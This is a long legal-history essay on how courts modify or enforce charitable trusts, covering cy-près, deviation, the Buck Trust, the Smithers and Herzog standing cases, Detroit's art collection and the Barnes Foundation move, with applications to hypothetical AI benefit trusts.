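Suppose the school's founder had ordered the bank to keep her million in government bonds, and inflation was eroding their value. The school would still be operating, so the bank could not easily show that the trust's purpose had failed. It could instead ask a court for deviation, which doesn't require the purpose to have failed. Under section 412 of the Uniform Trust Code, as enacted in Maine, a court may change a term if circumstances "not anticipated by the settlor" have arisen and the change will further the trust's purposes. The court should follow the settlor's probable intention as far as it can, but nobody has to prove that she had a general charitable intent.

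The test is easier still to meet for administrative terms, which govern how the trustees run the trust. A court may change one that is impracticable or wasteful, or that impairs the trust's administration, even if the founder foresaw the problem. JD Supra gives the example of a trust that may hold only "insured bank accounts and government securities", and says the practical effect of deviation is hard to distinguish from that of cy-près. Section 412 also covers dispositive terms, which settle who receives what. A requirement to pay everyone the same AI dividend would be a dispositive term, as would a requirement to pay it every year.

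Whether a term counts as part of a trust's purpose or as administration depends on how broadly a judge describes the purpose. A school's address is a detail if the founder wanted "to educate the town's children", but it is part of the purpose if she wanted "a school on Elm Street". A lawyer who wants a change will therefore describe the purpose in general terms and treat everything else as administration. In 2005 a Washington appeals court used deviation to lift a restriction on selling a church's land because it considered the restriction administrative. The same doctrine allowed the Barnes Foundation to move an art collection that its founder had required to stay where it was.

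A founder who transfers shares in an AI company to a trust might forbid the trustees to sell them, so that the public keeps its stake. A judge could treat that ban as an administrative term and lift it if the company began to fail. But if the deed made public ownership of the company part of the trust's purpose, the trustees would find it harder to persuade a judge to lift the ban.

### How the threshold fell

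American courts gradually dropped their objections to cy-près. Twenty-one jurisdictions first applied it between 1900 and 1949, and by 2004 every state except Alaska and North Dakota had accepted it. The conditions for using it also loosened, as the main texts show.

| Text | When a court may act | General charitable intent | How close the new purpose must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Jackson v. Phillips* (1867) | The purpose is impracticable or illegal | The court must find it | As near as possible to the donor's directions |
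| *Restatement (Second) of Trusts* (1959) | The purpose is impossible, impracticable or illegal | The settlor must have shown it | Within the settlor's general intention |
| Uniform Trust Code, section 413 (2000) | The purpose is unlawful, impracticable, impossible or wasteful | Presumed | Consistent with the settlor's charitable purposes |
| *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, section 67 (2003) | As in the Code | Presumed, unless the deed provides otherwise | Reasonably close |
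| Charities Act 2011 (England and Wales) | Several grounds, including that the purpose is no longer a suitable and effective use of the property | Not needed once the gift has taken effect | Close, but weighed against present-day needs |

Montana kept the older American rule until 2013. Its statute, *Cy pres doctrine* (Montana Code Annotated, 2009), required proof of a general intention and a purpose that had become impossible, impracticable or illegal. Vermont's current law, *Cy pres* (Vermont Statutes Online), by contrast, has the Code's four grounds and provides that trust property does not return to the settlor or her successors if the trust's purpose fails. Utah revised its trust code in 2025, and the new text, in *Cy pres* (Counsel Stack, 2026), keeps "wasteful" as a ground.

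The Code leaves settlors one way to take property out of charity. In the words of Utah Code's *Cy pres*, a clause that would pass the property to a non-charitable beneficiary "prevails over the power of the court". In the uniform text, such a clause prevails only if the property returns to a settlor who is still alive or the trust is less than 21 years old. The school's founder could therefore provide that her million comes back to her if the school closes, but her grandchildren could not rely on such a clause a century later.

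Small funds can avoid much of the procedure. Under section 414 of the Code, the trustee of a trust worth less than $50,000 may end it without a court order if the fund is too small to justify its running costs. The trustee must still distribute the money in a way that serves the trust's purposes. The Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act, which 49 states had adopted by 2015, covers gifts that charities hold themselves. If a fund is worth less than $25,000 and is more than 20 years old, the charity may change an unlawful, impracticable, impossible or wasteful restriction after notifying the attorney general and waiting 60 days. States can alter these figures. A bank holding money for a school could not normally use the second rule, because the bank is not itself a charity.

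England has gone further. Section 61 of the *Charities Act 2011* requires trustees to seek a new purpose when the old one needs replacing. Section 62 allows a change if others already provide adequately for the purpose, or if the area or class of people the founder named is no longer suitable. Under section 67, the court or the Charity Commission must consider the spirit of the gift, the value of staying close to the original purpose, and whether the new purpose suits current social and economic conditions. Sections 63 to 66 deal mainly with money from failed fundraising appeals. A 2022 Act simplified the rules on those appeals and let the trustees of unincorporated charities change their purposes by resolution if the Commission consents, so many of them no longer need a cy-près scheme.

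Ryan's study suggests that American judges have changed their practice as well as their rules. He collected published opinions on cy-près from the country's founding to 2019 and found that courts gradually became more likely to apply it. They were less likely to apply it if the deed would pass the property to someone else or return it to the family, and much more likely to apply it to educational and medical trusts, which are among the safest legal forms for an AI benefit trust. Because the study covers only published opinions, it misses most petitions that nobody opposed.

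Courts still refuse some requests to change a trust. In 2003 the Supreme Court of Nebraska would not let a university turn a student loan fund into scholarships, because the university could still make the loans. A lower threshold for changes weakens the founder's terms, but it also protects the fund. In 1850, if a trust's purpose failed, the whole gift could go back to the heirs. Today the gift will usually stay in charity, though a judge may choose how it is used.

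### The Buck Trust

The best-known refusal in modern American law concerned a fund that became much richer than its founder had expected. Beryl Buck lived in Marin County, a wealthy area north of San Francisco. She died in 1975, leaving most of her estate to care for the county's needy and for "other non-profit charitable, religious or educational purposes in that county". Each of the five wills she had made since 1961 limited the money to Marin.

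Her main asset was 69,156 shares in Belridge Oil. *The Buck Trust* (Dale 1987) reports that the tax authorities valued them at about $170 each after her death. In 1979 Shell bought the company for $3,665 a share, which raised the value of the trust's holding from about $11.7 million to $253 million. By early 1987 the trust was worth about $450 million. Marin was then the second-wealthiest county in the United States.

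Buck had asked the San Francisco Foundation, a charity serving five counties, to distribute the income. The foundation knew about the Shell sale when it accepted the job. Its later account, *The Unique Challenge of the Buck Trust*, describes giving tens of millions of dollars a year to the richest county in the region, far more than it gave the other four combined. Community groups elsewhere pressed it to share the money.

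The foundation, like most community foundations, had a "variance power", a right under its own rules to change the purpose of a gift without going to court. Using it required a unanimous vote of the foundation's distribution committee. In January 1984 four members voted to change the restriction, two voted against and one abstained. The foundation then asked a California court to use cy-près.

The foundation argued that the fund was now so large, and Marin so rich, that spending all the income there was "impracticable", "inexpedient" and "inefficient". It did not argue that Marin had run out of charitable needs. After a three-year transition, it wanted to spend an unspecified share of the income in the other four counties. A 1979 legal memorandum for the foundation had warned that no American court had yet applied cy-près so liberally.

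The trial began in February 1986 before Judge Homer Thompson, with about three dozen lawyers. Early on, he excluded evidence about needs in the other counties. The foundation could still try to show that its Marin grants were inefficient, so its staff testified against programs they had praised for years. The charities that had received the grants were furious. California's attorney general, whose office had earlier suggested that Marin might reach "charitable surplus or saturation", now defended Buck's terms.

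In July the foundation dropped its petition and resigned as trustee, and most of the other parties agreed not to sue it. A group of 46 objectors still wanted the money shared, so Thompson had to rule. On August 15 he refused to change the trust. "Neither inefficiency nor ineffective philanthropy constitutes impracticability", he wrote. He also found that Buck had meant the money for Marin whatever its value. The trust paid more than $12 million in legal fees, including about $3.9 million for the foundation's own lawyers.

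Nobody appealed, so the decision remains that of a single trial judge and does not bind other courts. Dale points out that the foundation's lawyers had expected from the start to need an appeal, because only a higher court could widen the law.

People outside Marin could still benefit after the refusal, because Buck had required the trustees to spend the money in the county but had not limited who could gain from it. In August 1987 Thompson considered 21 proposals for major projects that might benefit "all humankind", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Charity Groups Vying for Buck’s $438-Million Fund*. He chose three, including a research centre on ageing. A new trustee had taken over that January. Marin Community Foundation's *Our History* puts the fund at more than $1 billion today, after more than $1 billion in grants.

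### Would "wasteful" have changed the result?

Reformers who disliked the Buck decision used it to argue for adding waste to the grounds for cy-près. The new ground probably would not have saved the foundation's case. The *Restatement (Third)* explains that "wasteful" applies when a trust has far more money than its purpose needs, and that a "better use" elsewhere is not enough. The foundation had essentially offered to prove that there was a better use elsewhere.

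California law already gave courts some power over surplus trust income. In the 1980 case *Estate of Puckett*, available from Counsel Stack, an appeals court quoted a leading treatise's view that cy-près generally applies to income a trust can't use for its stated purposes. The foundation's files made such a surplus hard to prove. Its director had written in January 1983 that worthwhile applications from Marin "substantially" exceeded the available income and would probably do so for at least five years. A consultant it hired then reported that no level of giving was likely to eliminate a community's legitimate needs.

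If the trustees spent 5% of the trust's $450 million each year, they would spend $22.5 million, or about $100 for each of the county's 227,000 residents. A county can easily spend that much on clinics, schools and housing, and Buck had allowed any charitable purpose within its borders.

The word "wasteful" could still have changed the trial, because a judge asked to decide whether spending is wasteful would have more reason to hear what the same money could do elsewhere. Some judges might also read the Code's unqualified "wasteful" more broadly than the *Restatement*'s drafters did. The foundation would have had a stronger case under English law, because it could have argued that Marin was no longer a suitable area for a fund of that size.

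An AI benefit trust could run into the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a company gives shares worth $10 million to retrain workers in one city, and their value rises a thousandfold to $10 billion. At some point the trustees would run out of workers to retrain, and a court could release the excess under either the old surplus cases or the new ground. If the deed covered any charitable purpose in the city, the company's choice of city would be much harder to overturn.

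### The argument over wider cy-près

People who want judges to intervene more freely argue that donors have limited foresight. Buck chose Marin when her shares were worth a small fraction of their later price. John Simon, a Yale law professor who advised the foundation, argued that most foundations match the breadth of their giving to the size of their funds, and that it was fair to ask whether Buck would have wanted to be the one exception. A strict rule also leaves living people to bear the consequences of a dead person's mistake. *The Intention of the Settlor Under the UTC* (Newman, 2005) quotes the trusts scholar Austin Scott's view that society's welfare requires limits on "the hand of the dead".

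Opponents reply that a judge who claims to know what a founder would have wanted may be substituting their own priorities. Buck's lawyer and neighbour, John Elliott Cook, insisted that she would have kept the money in Marin however much there was, and the court believed him. Lopez argues in *A Revaluation of Cy Pres Redux* that section 413 of the Code gives too much weight to the public interest. He would reverse its presumption, so that courts start by assuming that a founder wanted only the purpose she named.

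That change would sometimes take money out of charity, because property from a failed trust could go back to the founder's family. A founder who cares most that her wealth reaches the public should prefer the Code's presumption, while one who would rather have no school than a different school should prefer Lopez's. *Restricted Charitable Gifts* adds that the public may disagree with both the donor and the charity about what is good for society.

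The more practical objection is that people will give less if they can't rely on their terms. In 1987 Dale found many statements of this fear but knew of no data to test it. He suggested checking whether giving had fallen in Britain after Parliament greatly widened cy-près in 1960. American states adopted the Uniform Trust Code in different years, so researchers could also compare bequests before and after each adoption, much as Sitkoff and Schanzenbach did with trust assets and the perpetuities rule. Ryan's data can't be used to test the fear, because he counted court opinions, not gifts.

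The Buck case contains some indirect evidence. Cook testified that he would not have recommended the San Francisco Foundation had he known about its variance power, so at least one donor's adviser thought the power mattered. A few months after the ruling, a national association of community foundations ran an advertisement in the *New York Times Book Review* promising donors that their gifts would live on "always carrying out the purpose you originally established". The advertisement did not mention the variance power. The association evidently thought that permanence would attract donors. Yet most community foundations had long had such a power and still received gifts, though Cook's testimony suggests that some donors did not know about it.

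## Who can enforce a trust, and what its settlor can still undo

Beryl Buck's terms survived partly because California's attorney general defended them in court. Judges rule only on cases that people bring, so the strength of a settlor's terms depends on who has the right to sue and whether they notice a breach. In many states the settlor can now sue as well. The settlor may also be able to change the trust without asking a judge.

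### Why the job falls to the attorney general

New York courts for a time treated charitable trusts as invalid because they have no legal beneficiaries who can sue a dishonest trustee. In England the attorney general sued on behalf of the Crown, a practice that *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (Lott, Boris and colleagues, 2016) traces to the fifteenth century. In 1844 the US Supreme Court held that courts could enforce charitable trusts even in a state with no statute on the subject. Such statutes now exist in 55 of the 56 American states and territories.

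Judges also wanted to limit who could sue. If every pupil, parent and neighbour could sue the school's trustee, the trustee might spend much of the founder's million on lawyers.

An attorney general can demand a charity's records, sue trustees who misuse its money and ask a court to remove them. In most states the office must be a party to any lawsuit over a charitable trust, so trustees who want new terms have good reason to seek its agreement first. If it agrees, the judge may hear no opposition. Attorneys general choose which cases to bring, so they can ignore a complaint.

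### A few hundred people for the whole country

The best count of staff in state charity offices is still the survey Lott and colleagues conducted in 2013 and 2014. They found about 355 lawyers and other staff in 48 jurisdictions. Charity oversight took up less than one full-time post in 31% of jurisdictions, fewer than three in another 21%, and ten or more in only 19%.

These offices often lack basic information. Only 30% of jurisdictions required charitable trusts to register, compared with 60% for charities in general. About 43% of attorneys general had a right to notice when charities merged, but only 14% had that right when a charity amended its articles. In interviews, 62% of offices named fundraising abuses as a common area of enforcement, and 36% named trusts.

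The survey recorded which powers the offices used but not how often. Cindy Lott told the Chronicle of Philanthropy, in *Many States Don't Have a Full-Time Charity Regulator, Report Says*, that many actions are "quiet undertakings" that never reach a court or the press. So an outsider can't easily tell an office that settles many disputes by letter from one that does nothing. The Urban Institute later analyzed the same data and linked staffing levels to the scope of an office's enforcement. A trust as large as Anthropic's $74 billion Public Benefit Fund could easily employ more lawyers than most states assign to all their charities.

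### Donors who went to court

In 1987 and 1988 the Carl J. Herzog Foundation gave the University of Bridgeport $250,000 for scholarships in medical subjects. The university spent it on nursing students, then closed its nursing school in 1991. The foundation sued, alleging that the money had gone into general funds. In *Carl J. Herzog Foundation, Inc. v. University of Bridgeport* (1997), the Connecticut Supreme Court held that the foundation had no standing because it had not reserved any control over the gift.

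The foundation had relied on a statute that let a charity drop a restriction with the donor's written consent. It argued that if the charity needed a donor's consent, the donor must be able to go to court when the charity failed to ask for it. The majority replied that the drafters of the model statute had expressly denied donors a right to enforce restrictions, partly to protect their tax deductions. It also accepted colleges' warning that they would face a large number of lawsuits if donors could sue. A dissenting judge objected that the university could now double-cross its donor with impunity "unless an elected attorney general does something about it".

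Four years later a New York court sided with the donor. R. Brinkley Smithers, a recovered alcoholic, had promised a Manhattan hospital $10 million in 1971 for a treatment centre. In 1995, a year after his death, the hospital announced it would sell the centre's building and move the patients into a hospital ward. His widow, Adele, demanded the accounts, and the hospital disclosed it had been moving endowment money into its general funds. The attorney general investigated, and the hospital returned nearly $5 million.

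In 1998, however, the attorney general agreed to let the hospital sell the building and keep all but $1 million of the proceeds. Mrs Smithers sued on behalf of her husband's estate. A newly elected attorney general supported her request for a hearing, but later reached his own settlement with the hospital. That settlement committed the entire net proceeds of the $15 million sale to the treatment programme. He now argued, as his predecessor had, that she had no standing.

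In *Smithers v. St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital Center* (2001), Justice Ellerin, writing for the majority, held that Smithers's estate could sue alongside the attorney general. She noted that the attorney general's office apparently had no procedure for checking that the hospital kept its word. The office had learned of the detoxification unit's closure only by reading Mrs Smithers's court papers. The dissenting judge pointed out that Smithers himself had agreed to a sale in 1981 and that the new settlement met almost all of his widow's complaints. The court was deciding only whether she could sue, so it took her account of the facts as true.

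Section 405(c) of the Uniform Trust Code, which 30 states had enacted by 2016, gives settlors this right. States have altered the list of other people who may sue. Illinois's *760 ILCS 3/405* keeps the Code's phrase "among others", while *Mass. General Laws c.203E § 405* omits it. Vermont's *Charitable purposes; enforcement* lists the attorney general, fellow trustees and anyone with a "special interest" in the trust. North Carolina's *Enforcement of charitable gift or trust* has the widest list, adding district attorneys, beneficiaries and "any other interested party".

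A special interest usually means a stake that sets someone apart from the general public. In *Herbst v. University of Colorado Foundation* (2022), two graduates, a student and a donor who had once been a foundation trustee sued over the foundation's poor investment returns in 2009. The court found they lacked such an interest. Faegre Drinker's *Colorado Court Reaffirms UPMIFA's Standing Requirements* adds that they had sought $1 billion for themselves and others like them. The same rule could prevent people owed an AI dividend from suing, since each would have the same interest as millions of others.

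Even a donor who gets into court may never get a ruling. The Robertson family sued Princeton University over an endowment for training students for government careers, and settled in 2008 after six years. The James G. Martin Center's *A New Kansas Law Protects Donor Intent*, which favours stronger rights for donors, reports that Princeton gave up roughly $100 million and kept roughly $800 million.

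### The donor-intent statutes

Section 405(c) covers only trusts, so it does not help a donor who gives money directly to a university corporation, as the Herzog Foundation did. Some states have filled this gap for endowments. Iowa did so in 2008 and Kansas in 2023, the year Ohio's legislature rejected a similar proposal, according to Faegre Drinker's *Kansas Allows Donor Standing Under UPMIFA* (2023). Georgia and Kentucky followed. Montana became the fifth state in April 2025, according to the firm's *Montana Allows Donor Standing for Endowment Violations*.

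Under the Montana Legislature's *Safeguarding Endowment Gifts Act* (2025), a donor can sue a charity for breaching a gift agreement even if she reserved no right to do so. She must give the charity 90 days' notice and file within three years of discovering the breach. Her executor, or someone she named in the agreement, can sue in her place. The Act applies to agreements made as far back as 1975. A judge can order the charity to comply but can't award the donor damages or return her money, so the Act is little use to a donor who regrets her gift. It doesn't change cy-près or the attorney general's powers.

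Similar bills failed in Florida, Oklahoma and South Carolina in 2026. The Philanthropy Roundtable's *Protecting Donor Privacy and Donor Intent Across the Country* attributes this largely to a lack of time. The Roundtable wrote the model bill and also promotes a second one to stop state officials from adding to charities' filing requirements. A state that passed both would let donors sue but make it harder for its attorney general to collect information.

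### What a settlor with second thoughts can do

A right to enforce the terms doesn't help a founder who wants to escape them. Suppose the school's founder has quarrelled with the headmaster and wants her million to go to a hospital instead. Her best chance is a power she reserved in the deed, because she can't add one after signing. She might have reserved a right to approve the school's plans, as Smithers did with his treatment centre, or to take the money back if the school broke a condition. Tax law discourages such powers. As the Connecticut judges explained, a donor gets no income tax deduction unless she has given up "dominion and control" of the property and any chance that the gift will fail is "so remote as to be negligible". Someone giving away a billion dollars in shares would have to give up a very large deduction to keep the right to change her mind.

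The deed might let her appoint and remove trustees. She could then replace the bank with her friends, but they would owe the school the same duty. Her choice of trustees matters more if the deed leaves them wide discretion. If the purpose is "education in the town", for example, the new trustees could close the school and pay for evening classes. If the deed doesn't let her remove trustees, she would have to ask a court to remove the bank. Under the Uniform Trust Code she would need grounds such as a serious breach of trust or a persistent failure to run the trust properly, and a disagreement with the headmaster would not be enough.

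An amendment clause can give the founder more control. The Code allows a deed to give a trustee or anyone else a power to change or end the trust, though the holder must normally use it in good faith and with regard to the trust's purposes. To be exempt from tax, a charity must also commit its assets permanently to charitable use. The founder might therefore be able to redirect the assets from the school to the hospital, but not to herself.

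If the deed gives the founder no powers, she could try to persuade everyone to agree. The pupils can't consent on the public's behalf, but the attorney general could decline to object. The founder, the bank and the attorney general would still need a judge's approval. The judge should refuse, because the school is still running and its purpose has not failed, but there might be nobody in court to argue this. In the Smithers case, the hospital and the attorney general did not get court approval in 1998, although New York law required it.

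In many states, trustees of private trusts can "decant" them, which means moving the assets into a new trust with different terms. The Uniform Trust Decanting Act, a model statute from 2015, excludes trusts held solely for charitable purposes. Charitable trustees with a broad power to make grants can get a similar result by giving the whole fund to a new charity. The bank could not do this for the hospital, because the founder's deed names the school.

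The bank might instead move the trust to a state with looser rules or fewer officials. Under the Code's uniform text, it could move the trust's administration after giving 60 days' notice, but if the attorney general objected, the bank would need a court's approval. The move would not automatically change which state's law governs the deed's meaning.

A founder needs no legal power over a trust to stop giving it money. Smithers stopped paying in 1978, when he had given only slightly more than half of the $10 million, complaining that the hospital had not kept to his terms. He completed the gift in 1983, after the hospital had agreed to written restrictions. He used this leverage to protect his original purpose, but another settlor could use it to press for a new one. A binding pledge would weaken the leverage, since the trustees could sue for the money. An AI company that made voluntary yearly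 donations to a trust could threaten to stop them. It would have less leverage over a trust that already owned shares in the company, though the company's directors could still decide not to pay dividends.

### The Detroit Institute of Arts

In 2013 Detroit could not pay its debts, but it owned one of the country's leading art collections. Kevyn Orr, the emergency manager running the city, warned that the art could go towards those debts. The Bond Buyer's *Detroit Art Off-Limits, Says AG* valued the collection at more than $1 billion. No trust deed covered it, but on June 13, about a month before the city filed for bankruptcy, Michigan's attorney general, Bill Schuette, argued in *Opinion No. 7272* (2013) that the city held the art in a charitable trust.

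A private charity founded the museum in 1885 under a law that required it to show its art to the public and barred it from selling its general collection. The charity gave the collection to the city in 1919, and another state law required the city to use it "faithfully" for the same purposes. Michigan law required no special words to create a charitable trust, so in Schuette's view the city had become a trustee for the people of Michigan. He thought the trust also covered works the city later bought with its own money, because they had joined a single collection with a single purpose. He also noted that the city's accounts put no value on the museum's art, although they listed $29.8 million of other city artworks.

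The creditors replied that the art was a municipal asset and that the city had to raise money from it. The museum's operating agreement stated that the city would "retain title to and ownership of" the collection, but a trustee also has title, so those words fit either side's case.

The parties settled. Foundations pledged $366 million over 20 years to the city's pension funds, the museum pledged another $100 million, and the state paid $194.8 million. In return, the city agreed to transfer the art to the museum's nonprofit corporation, which would hold it in a perpetual charitable trust. Schuette approved the deal, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Michigan Attorney General Approves Deal to Protect Art in Detroit Bankruptcy*.

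Judge Steven Rhodes approved the settlement too, in November 2014. He had to decide only whether it was reasonable, so he estimated each side's chances without ruling on the trust. In his opinion for the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Michigan (2014), he concluded that the attorney general's position "would almost certainly prevail", but only after years of costly litigation. That prediction does not bind a judge deciding whether another city holds its museum's art in trust.

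Rhodes had also found, in his *Oral Opinion on the Record* (2014), that the creditors could not have taken the art in any case, because Michigan law bars them from seizing municipal property. The remaining danger was that the city would choose to sell it, but a sale was less attractive because Schuette and the museum would have fought it in court.

### An enforcer who answers to voters

Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, which gives attorneys general a reason to defend popular charities and neglect the rest. Detroit fits this pattern, since voters in three counties had approved a property tax for the museum in November 2012, and by 2014 the tax supplied almost 70% of the museum's budget. Schuette ended his opinion with an appeal to public feeling, writing that the people had never "demanded that their most precious cultural resources be sold". Pennsylvania's attorney general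 likewise opposed a locally unpopular sale of the Hershey chocolate company.

The Smithers case partly fits. A small treatment centre had few voters behind it, and one attorney general accepted a poor settlement, though his successor got a much better one. The Buck case points the other way, because California's attorney general, who answered to the whole state, defended a rich county's claim against four neighbours with far more voters. A few famous disputes can't show how these officials treat ordinary trusts. Researchers could compare states that elect their attorneys general with those that appoint them, but they would first need to know how often each office acts.

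If attorneys general do follow their voters' wishes, one would be keen to defend an AI benefit trust that paid every resident of the state. But a trust that spent most of its money abroad would depend on an attorney general whose voters gained little from it and might prefer to keep the money at home.

An enforcer who answered to nobody would be worse, because the public would have no remedy if that person neglected the trust, befriended the trustees or followed private preferences. Voters can at least replace an attorney general, and a new one may abandon a bad settlement, as happened in New York. Ellerin kept the attorney general as an enforcer and let the donor sue too. A donor has her own reasons to care about a gift that voters ignore, and if she and the attorney general disagree, a judge can decide between them. Elon Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, tried to act as this kind of enforcer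 when he sued the company.

This second enforcer may not last long. Section 405(c) names the settlor but not her descendants, and an executor normally winds up an estate within a few years. If a trust runs for centuries, the attorney general will therefore be its main outside enforcer for most of that time, unless its deed appoints someone else.

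## The Barnes Foundation: a court moves a collection its founder had fixed in place

Albert Barnes, a Philadelphia drug manufacturer, left a famous collection of modern art under a trust deed that told his trustees to keep every picture where he had hung it. In 2004 a Pennsylvania judge let them move the gallery from the suburbs to the centre of the city. The foundation was running out of money, and donors had offered to rescue it only if it moved. The attorney general, who was supposed to be the trust's main outside enforcer, supported the move.

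### What Barnes ordered

Barnes grew up poor, trained as a doctor and made his fortune from Argyrol, an antiseptic used in newborns' eyes. From 1912 he bought modern paintings in bulk, including about fifty Cézannes. He arranged them in "ensembles", which might put a masterpiece next to a student's picture or an iron tool so that pupils could compare them. In December 1922 he set up the Barnes Foundation, a non-profit corporation that held the art in trust. He gave it $6 million and built it a gallery in Lower Merion, a wealthy suburb.

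Goldman's *Just What the Doctor Ordered* sets out the deed's main terms. The paintings were to stay "in exactly the places they are" when Barnes and his wife died. The public could visit free of charge on Saturdays, and the trustees could invest only in government bonds. Barnes also banned receptions, dinners and dances in the buildings, and promised that the foundation would pay the legal fees of any Pennsylvania citizen who sued to stop one. Another clause, reproduced in ArtsJournal's *Albert Barnes' Shaken Foundation* (2023), barred the trustees from lending or selling any picture after his death.

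The deed did not expressly forbid moving the gallery. The bylaws placed it in Lower Merion, and Barnes may have thought that was enough to keep it there. He did specify that if the trust ever became impossible to run, its property should go to a similar purpose through an existing institution in Philadelphia or its suburbs.

Barnes also changed his mind about who should control the board. According to Diverse: Issues In Higher Education's *A Battle of Wills*, the 1922 terms let the University of Pennsylvania and an art academy nominate the trustees once he and his wife had died. He later fell out with the university and gave four of the five seats to Lincoln University, a historically Black institution. The magazine dates this change to 1950, while the Barnes Foundation's *The Barnes and Lincoln University* dates it to 1951. Barnes died in a car accident in July 1951.

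### The first changes

The state first went to court to enforce the deed. In 1958 the attorney general asked a court to make the trustees explain why they were still keeping the public out, although the foundation paid no tax because it was a public charity. The trial court dismissed the petition, but the state's highest court revived it. Musmanno (1960), in *Commonwealth v. Barnes Foundation*, pointed out that Barnes had wanted "the plain people", who worked in shops, factories and schools, to have free access to the gallery after he and his wife died. The judge rejected the trustees' claim that they could exclude the public altogether. In 1961 a court order opened the gallery.

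After that, most requests for changes came from the trustees. WHYY's *Barnes move leaves tangled legal legacy, lingering hard feelings* reports at least 20 trips to court since Barnes's death. The table lists the smaller changes Goldman describes.

| Barnes's term | What the courts allowed |
|---|---|
| Public admission on Saturdays | A second day (1960), Sunday afternoons (1967) and one more day (1995) |
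| Free entry | A charge of $1 (1963), then $5 (1995) |
| Only government bonds | Ordinary trust investments (1995) |
| No society functions | Fundraising events (1996) |
| Gallery closed in July and August | Summer opening (1998) |

Some of these changes were easy to justify. Barnes explained in a 1946 letter that he closed the gallery in summer because the air conditioning of his day could not protect the paintings from heat and damp. A new climate system had solved that problem by 1998.

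The dispute over the ban on parties was harder. Judge Stanley Ott, who took over the Barnes cases in 1994, held that the ban covered fundraising events. He let the trustees give a dinner for 540 paying guests in a tent outside, but made them cancel the gallery tour. The Superior Court, an appeals court, overruled him on fundraising, holding that Barnes had banned only parties held purely for the guests' enjoyment.

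### Where the money went

The investment rule would have caused serious losses even if the trustees had managed the money perfectly. Goldman cites an estimate that Barnes's $6 million was worth about $70 million in 2002 dollars. If the trustees had spent the interest on their bonds and preserved the original sum, it would have lost about 91% of its buying power to inflation by 2002. Ott did not relax the rule until 1995, when it was 73 years old.

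Lawsuits cost the foundation more. In their 2003 petition, the trustees complained of "litigation costs and distractions" over the previous decade. Local zoning rules also limited how many visitors they could admit. An audit of the years 1993 to 1998 described financial and management problems within the foundation that had helped deplete the endowment, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Barnes Audit Details Management Troubles* (2003).

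The foundation also gave up permanent support from a trust that Violette de Mazia, a former director, had left for it. Under a settlement, the trust would pay the foundation $2.75 million over six years and could then give its money to other organisations. Ott refused to approve the settlement because it broke de Mazia's terms, but the Superior Court approved it in 1996.

None of these accounts divides the total loss among the bond rule, the lawsuits and the managers. The division matters because a bad investment rule is a reason to change the rule and bad management is a reason to replace the managers, but neither is obviously a reason to move the pictures. Pennsylvania courts had not been strict about this. In 1911 a court let the trustee of a Catholic boys' school sell the coal under its farm. The mining made the ground collapse, and the court then let the trustee move the school.

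### The tour

In 1992 the trustees asked to send more than 80 paintings on tour to raise money quickly for repairs. The deed forbade loans but also required the trustees to keep the buildings in first-class condition. Judge Louis Stefan, Ott's predecessor, accepted that the two duties conflicted and allowed one tour, to Washington, Paris and Tokyo. The pictures would then go on show at the Philadelphia Museum of Art until the gallery was ready.

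In 1994 Stefan added Fort Worth and Toronto to the tour, which would bring in another $6.2 million, and reserved that money for building work. He reminded the trustees that they had called the tour a "once in a lifetime" opportunity. The next year the trustees asked to add Munich. Ott refused because the six approved stops were expected to raise $14.6 million and the repairs would cost only $11.1 million.

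The Superior Court reversed Ott about a month after the trustees filed their request. In a later opinion explaining the order, Judge Tamilia criticised him for a "technical application of the trust agreement" that would deny the foundation a chance to enlarge its endowment. Stefan had allowed loans because he thought the repairs could not otherwise go ahead, but within three years the appeal court allowed another loan largely because it would make money.

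### The $150 million offer

In September 2002 the trustees asked to rewrite the foundation's governing documents. The Pew Charitable Trusts, the Lenfest Foundation and the Annenberg Foundation had offered to help raise $150 million if the trustees moved the gallery to Philadelphia, expanded the board from five members to fifteen, and loosened other terms of the deed. Lincoln University, which used to nominate four of the five trustees, now nominates five of the fifteen.

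The trustees relied mainly on the doctrine of deviation. Under Pennsylvania's version, they had to show that, because of circumstances Barnes had not anticipated, obeying his terms would "defeat or substantially impair" the trust's purposes. A court could let trustees move an institution under this rule unless its location was an essential part of the founder's purpose.

The trustees therefore used the charter's broad words to describe the purpose as education and the appreciation of art. They kept the clause about keeping paintings "in exactly the places" Barnes had left them. They read this as requiring them to preserve each picture's position within its ensemble, which they could do on new walls in Philadelphia.

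### Ott's two opinions

On January 29, 2004, Ott approved the larger board, which he considered an administrative matter, but he was not yet persuaded about moving the collection. The trustees had to prove "clearly and convincingly" that the move was necessary, and he wanted to know whether it was "the least drastic deviation" that would stabilise the foundation.

Judge Ott ordered the foundation to find out whether it could raise at least $50 million by selling Ker-Feal, a country estate Barnes had owned, or art not on display in the gallery. He also asked for a business plan for the new gallery. Museums generally regard selling art to pay running costs as unethical, but Super Lawyers' *Keeping Matisse in the Hood* quotes Ott's view that this objection "may have to yield to the donor's expressed wishes".

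Ott was scathing about the attorney general's office. He said it had an "absolute duty to probe, challenge and question" the plan, and it was the only party that could demand information about other options. Instead it had announced its support before the hearings and "merely sat as second chair" to the foundation's lawyers. Ott had to raise questions about the plan's finances himself. Three students who opposed the move could advise the court but could not appeal.

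Ott heard six more days of evidence that September. The students argued that the foundation could solve its problems by selling land and stored art, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tug of war over Barnes paintings*. On December 13 Ott ruled for the trustees. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge backs move by Barnes Gallery* (2004) reported that he concluded the foundation needed a more accessible site to avoid going broke and probably could not survive on sales alone.

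Under the approved plan, the gallery would move to Philadelphia, the old building would hold archives and a library next to the arboretum, and Ker-Feal would become a museum. Ott called this the least drastic change that would preserve the foundation, but he doubted that the foundation could raise enough money in later years. He wrote that "nothing could surprise us", recalling that the foundation had once vehemently denied that it would ever try to move the gallery.

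### Later challenges

Neither the trustees nor the attorney general had reason to appeal. A student named Jay Raymond tried, and the foundation and the attorney general asked the state's Supreme Court to deal with his case quickly. Saylor (2005), in *In Re Barnes Foundation*, held that Raymond had no right to appeal because he had never been a party. In February 2003 Ott had refused to let him join the case, and Raymond had not appealed the refusal within the 30 days allowed. The Supreme Court therefore did not consider whether Ott had been right about the move.

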